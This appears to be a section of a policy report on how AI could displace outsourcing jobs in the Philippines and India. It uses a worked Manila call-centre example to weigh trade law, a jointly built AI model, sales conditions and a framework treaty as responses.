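The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and earned about $38 billion, roughly 8% of national output. Many of its workers answer calls and messages for foreign companies. India's technology and outsourcing industry is larger, with more than 5 million workers and exports of over $200 billion a year.

AI can take over this work in two ways. A foreign customer can cancel its outsourcing contract and buy AI instead, or the outsourcing firm can keep the contract and replace most of its staff with AI. For example, an American bank might pay a Manila firm $20 million a year for 1,000 agents. Each agent earns $8,000 and costs the firm another $9,000 in rent, equipment and management, which leaves a profit of $3 million. Using AI instead of an agent costs $5,000 per job. The table assumes that the Philippine state collects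 20% of wages and profits, and that competition pushes the price of the partly automated contract down to $9 million.

| | People do all the work | The Manila firm automates 800 jobs | The bank buys AI directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank pays | $20 million | $9 million | $5 million |
| Stays in the Philippines | $20 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Goes to the AI company | $0 | $4 million | $5 million |
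| Philippine tax on wages and profit | $2.2 million | $0.64 million | $0 |

This is worse for the state than the earlier case of the insurer, whose higher profit made up for some of the lost tax. Here the bank that saves $15 million is in the United States, so the extra tax of about $3.2 million, at the American corporate rate of 21%, goes to the US government rather than the Philippine government.

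The UN tax talks would do little to change that, because the protocol under discussion gives taxing rights to the country where the customers are. If the Manila firm buys the AI, the Philippines could charge 5% on the $4 million, or $200,000. If the bank buys it, the customer is American, so the taxing right would go to the United States.

Pirie and Tang (2026), in *Sustaining human workforces in the AI era*, cite a warning by Sal Khan, head of the online school Khan Academy, that AI agents could displace much of the call-centre work in the Philippines. They want companies that profit from AI to pay for retraining, and suggest an AI tax to fund a basic income. Both ideas work best when the company that profits and the displaced worker are under the same government, which is usually not the case in outsourcing.

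How fast this will happen is uncertain. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The next year it began hiring people again because the quality of service had suffered. AI has improved since then, and a company can end an outsourcing contract without dismissing any of its own employees. Foreign call-centre workers may therefore lose their jobs before the bank's own staff do, and the labour laws of the bank's country would not cover them.

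### What trade law allows

The WTO's agreement on services, in force since 1995, lets each member list the services it will open to foreign suppliers. A country can keep foreign AI out of a service it did not list, as long as it treats all WTO members alike. It has less freedom with a listed service, even if it listed the service before modern AI existed. In 2009 the WTO's appeal judges held that China's promise to open the distribution of sound recordings covered music sent over the internet as well as discs. By the same reasoning, a promise to open telephone answering services probably covers an AI system that answers the phone.

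A country can still regulate a listed service if it treats foreign and domestic suppliers equally. For instance, it could require every call centre to let callers reach a person. A complete ban on AI in call centres would be riskier. In 2005 the appeal judges decided that an American ban on online betting amounted to a quota of zero, which broke an American promise to open that market.

The agreement has exceptions for public morals and public order, among others, but none for protecting jobs. The public order exception requires a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Mass unemployment might qualify, but the loss of 50,000 jobs in one industry probably would not. A government would also have to treat domestic and foreign companies consistently. The American ban failed partly because the United States appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races.

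For goods, a country can raise tariffs for several years when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry. This would be of little use against imported robots that replace warehouse workers, because the injured industry must make similar or competing goods, and warehouses do not make robots. WTO members were supposed to negotiate a similar safeguard for services in the 1990s but never agreed on one. A country that wants to restrict imported services it had promised to admit must therefore withdraw that promise, which takes at least three months' notice and usually means compensating the countries that lose sales.

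All these powers concern what a country lets in, but the Philippines would mainly lose exports. If the United States put a special tax on outsourcing, as a Senate bill proposed in 2025, the Philippines could complain to the WTO, provided the United States had promised to open the services concerned. It could not complain about a bank that bought software instead of outsourcing work, because WTO rules bind governments, not companies.

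Winning a case may not help a small country much. The Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda brought the betting case, and WTO arbitrators let it retaliate against up to $21 million of American trade a year, but the United States kept its restrictions. The WTO has also had no working appeal judges since 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments, so a losing government can often stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing it.

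### Building a model together

Countries that cannot keep AI out could try to own some of it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that middle powers pool their resources to build advanced AI. These countries have money, researchers or computing power, but not enough of all three to keep up with the leaders alone.

Ten countries could easily share the cost of the computing power to train one good model. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 chip typically performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a large training run, so 10,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ in about nine and a half months. The chips would cost about $310 million at 2025 prices.

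Keeping up would be much harder. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year, a group whose methods were a year behind would need six times as many chips to match the leaders, or about $1.9 billion worth. It would also have to pay for failed experiments and for researchers American companies want to hire. Most of the chips would be American designs, so the US government could slow the project by refusing export licences.

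In the Manila example, a joint model would help only if the outsourcing firm used it. The $4 million would then go to a company that the Philippines partly owned. With a 2% stake, the country's share would be $80,000, before costs. The 800 agents would still lose their jobs, and the bank could still buy American AI directly.

The outsourcing firm could also download a free model and run it on rented computers, which would be cheaper. China has released many such models, and WAICO's functions include supporting open-source AI. To be worth building, a joint model would have to offer something more, such as better Filipino or Hindi, or a guarantee that no foreign government could withdraw later versions. A country that fears being cut off by both powers might value that guarantee more than the profit.

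### Setting conditions for selling AI

A government could let AI companies sell in its market only if they follow certain rules. It might ask them to report how many jobs their systems replace, pay into a retraining fund, or keep a person available to review decisions. The European Union already applies its data protection and AI laws to foreign companies that serve people in Europe, and many of those companies comply because the market is too large to leave.

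A smaller market has less influence. If changing a product to meet the rules costs an AI company $100 million and its annual profit in the Philippines is $20 million, it may decide to leave. If ten similar countries adopted the rules, $200 million of annual profit would be at stake, and the company would have good reason to comply. The rules would need to be identical, since ten different versions could mean paying for ten different products.

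The group would also have to stay together. A member that dropped the rules could attract AI investment from the others, and the United States could encourage members to do so by threatening them with tariffs one at a time, just as it won its exemption from the minimum tax by threatening retaliation. WTO law would set limits too. If a country has no AI companies of its own, rules that apply equally to all suppliers will in practice affect only foreign ones, which could prompt a complaint.

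Conditions on sales suit countries that buy a lot of AI. They would give India more power than they would give the Philippines, and neither country could use them to influence what an American bank does in Ohio.

### A framework convention

The third option is to begin with a general treaty and add the difficult parts later. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by José Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, examines the prospects for a framework convention on AI. Such a convention sets out shared aims, creates a regular conference of its parties, and leaves specific duties to later treaties called protocols. A country can join the convention without accepting every protocol. For the transition, there might be separate protocols on dismissals, sharing AI income, and decisions reserved for people.

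Countries would probably have to negotiate a new treaty on AI labour rather than build on the Council of Europe's AI treaty (2024). The Council calls that treaty a framework convention and uses the preamble to welcome cooperation with states outside Europe, but the treaty is not about work and China has not signed it.

*Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a policy paper from the Bennett School at the University of Cambridge, recommends cooperation in specific areas instead of a general treaty, so that governments can show practical results without first agreeing on broad principles. It draws on 714 policy documents from the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO, which show what these organisations were willing to publish but not necessarily what their members will do. The advice still fits the match convention, which worked partly because it dealt with one substance in one product. But governments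 tend to pick the easy areas first, and the loss of exported services is not an easy one.

Framework conventions have a mixed record. Countries adopted a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985. A protocol limiting specific chemicals followed in 1987 and took effect in 1989. Nearly every country, including the United States and China, joined the 1992 climate convention, but its first protocol, adopted in 1997, did not take effect until 2005. That protocol set no emission limits for China, and the United States never ratified it. In January 2026, Trump announced that the United States would leave the convention itself.

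Negotiations to limit AI labour would probably resemble those on climate more than those on ozone, because almost every industry could use AI, just as almost every industry uses energy. A few companies made most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and they could develop substitutes. The first climate protocol entered into force 13 years after the climate convention. If an AI protocol took as long, a convention in 2027 would lead to binding limits in 2040.

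Two features of the ozone protocol are worth copying. Its parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, provided the majority includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. The change then binds every party without further ratification. An AI protocol could use the same method to update a notice period or a reporting threshold every year. But governments that distrust one another might refuse to accept rules that let others outvote them, and the United States would be especially likely to refuse.

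The other device is a fund, set up in 1990, through which richer countries have paid developing ones more than $4 billion to replace the chemicals. A similar fund could pay for retraining in countries that lose exported work. In the Manila example, a 5% levy on the bank's first-year saving of $15 million would raise $750,000, or $750 for each agent, a little over a month's wages. Only the United States could collect the levy from the bank, so Congress would be taxing an American company for the benefit of workers in Manila.
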